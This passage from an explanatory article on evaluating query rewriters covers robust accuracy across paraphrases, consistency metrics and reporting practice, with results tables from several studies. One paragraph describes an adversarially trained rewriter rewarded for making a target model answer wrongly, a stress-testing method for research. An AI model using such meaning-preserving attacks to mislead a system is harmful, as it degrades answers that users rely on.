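Average accuracy on one wording of each question also doesn't measure reliability. If ten people ask the same thing in ten ways, a good rewriter should help all ten get a correct answer. Evaluators can test this by giving the rewriter several paraphrases of each question and counting the question as correct only if the target model gets every version right.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, call this robust accuracy. They used it to test Qwen3-8B before and after training the model itself on difficult paraphrases. With up to eight paraphrases of each question in a set called SimpleQuestions, the results were:

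| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over all paraphrases | 21.2 | 26.4 |
| Every paraphrase answered correctly | 6.1 | 16.9 |
| At least one paraphrase answered correctly | 38.3 | 35.4 |

Training nearly tripled robust accuracy, while the share of questions the model could answer under at least one wording fell slightly. Training seems to have made the model more consistent on questions it could already answer, without adding many new facts. Average accuracy alone would have shown only a moderate gain.

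The difficult paraphrases came from a rewriter trained with the opposite of the usual goal: it earned a higher reward when the target model answered wrongly, provided a judge model considered the meaning unchanged. Among the SimpleQuestions that GPT-5 had answered correctly, a single paraphrase led to a wrong answer 9.9 percent of the time, and at least one of five paraphrases led to a wrong answer for 26.0 percent of questions. Some of these errors are probably due to chance, as in other tests of rewording.

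Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, measured consistency with a rewriter in front, though an untrained one. They wrote ten paraphrases of each user request with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. A GPT-4 judge then estimated how likely each answer was to beat one from GPT-4 itself. The scores for Llama-2-70B-chat were:

| Method | Average wording | Worst wording | Best wording |
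|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 |
| The model rewrites each request first | 15.7 | 1.0 | 49.8 |
| One answer combined from all wordings | 31.4 | 31.4 | 31.4 |

Rewriting made the worst case worse and almost halved the average. Combining all eleven wordings worked much better. At each step, the model averaged its next-token probabilities over the wordings, so every user got the same answer. This takes several times as much computing and requires access to the probabilities. It also doesn't reliably beat the average. The combined answer from the 13-billion-parameter Llama scored 17.3, below that model's average of 24.0.

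The rewriter in that study was a 2023 model with no training for the task, so its failure is weak evidence about current systems. Researchers don't seem to have run this test on the trained rewriters described in earlier sections. Those rewriters may make answers more consistent, or turn small differences between queries into larger ones, as BPO's did when it added a topic the user hadn't chosen.

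The test works only if the paraphrases keep the meaning. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) separates cosmetic rewordings, such as synonyms, from those that add a constraint, such as a region. An added constraint may call for a different answer. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) gives the paraphrasing model the reference answer and tells it to write only versions that have that answer. Evaluators who do this should check that the paraphrases don't reveal the answer.

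Repeated runs are as necessary here as they are when counting fixed and broken answers. The study of commercial recommendations runs each prompt 20 times. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) repeated its whole evaluation three times and found that rewording lowered accuracy by more than accuracy varied between runs.

Consistency is useful only alongside accuracy, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer is consistent. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) describes a task-level optimiser that scores prompts on both accuracy and flip rate, the share of answers that change when the prompt's wording does. The same combination could be used as a reward for training a per-query rewriter.

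### Reporting a test with a rewriter in front

When a rewriter edits queries before they reach the target model, the score measures the two models together. Evaluators should identify the exact version of each and report the target's score on the original queries next to the combined score. A company choosing a product may care only about the combined score, but someone who wants to know what the target itself can do also needs its score on rewrites that change only the wording.

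The report should also include:

- The number of answers fixed and broken, the variation between repeated runs, and the range of gains compatible with the results.
- The share of replies that hit the token limit, that a program couldn't read, or that declined to answer. Han and Kim recommend reporting the first two beside the main score.
- The average length of the answers and the total computing used, including any hidden reasoning by the rewriter and any candidate rewrites it discarded.
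- The questions used to train and select the rewriter, and any questions left out of the test. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, for example, states that 2 of 40 privacy-related test items dropped out because the model's provider blocked them.
- A random sample of original queries, rewrites and answers, including failures, so that readers can look for leaked answers and changed questions themselves.
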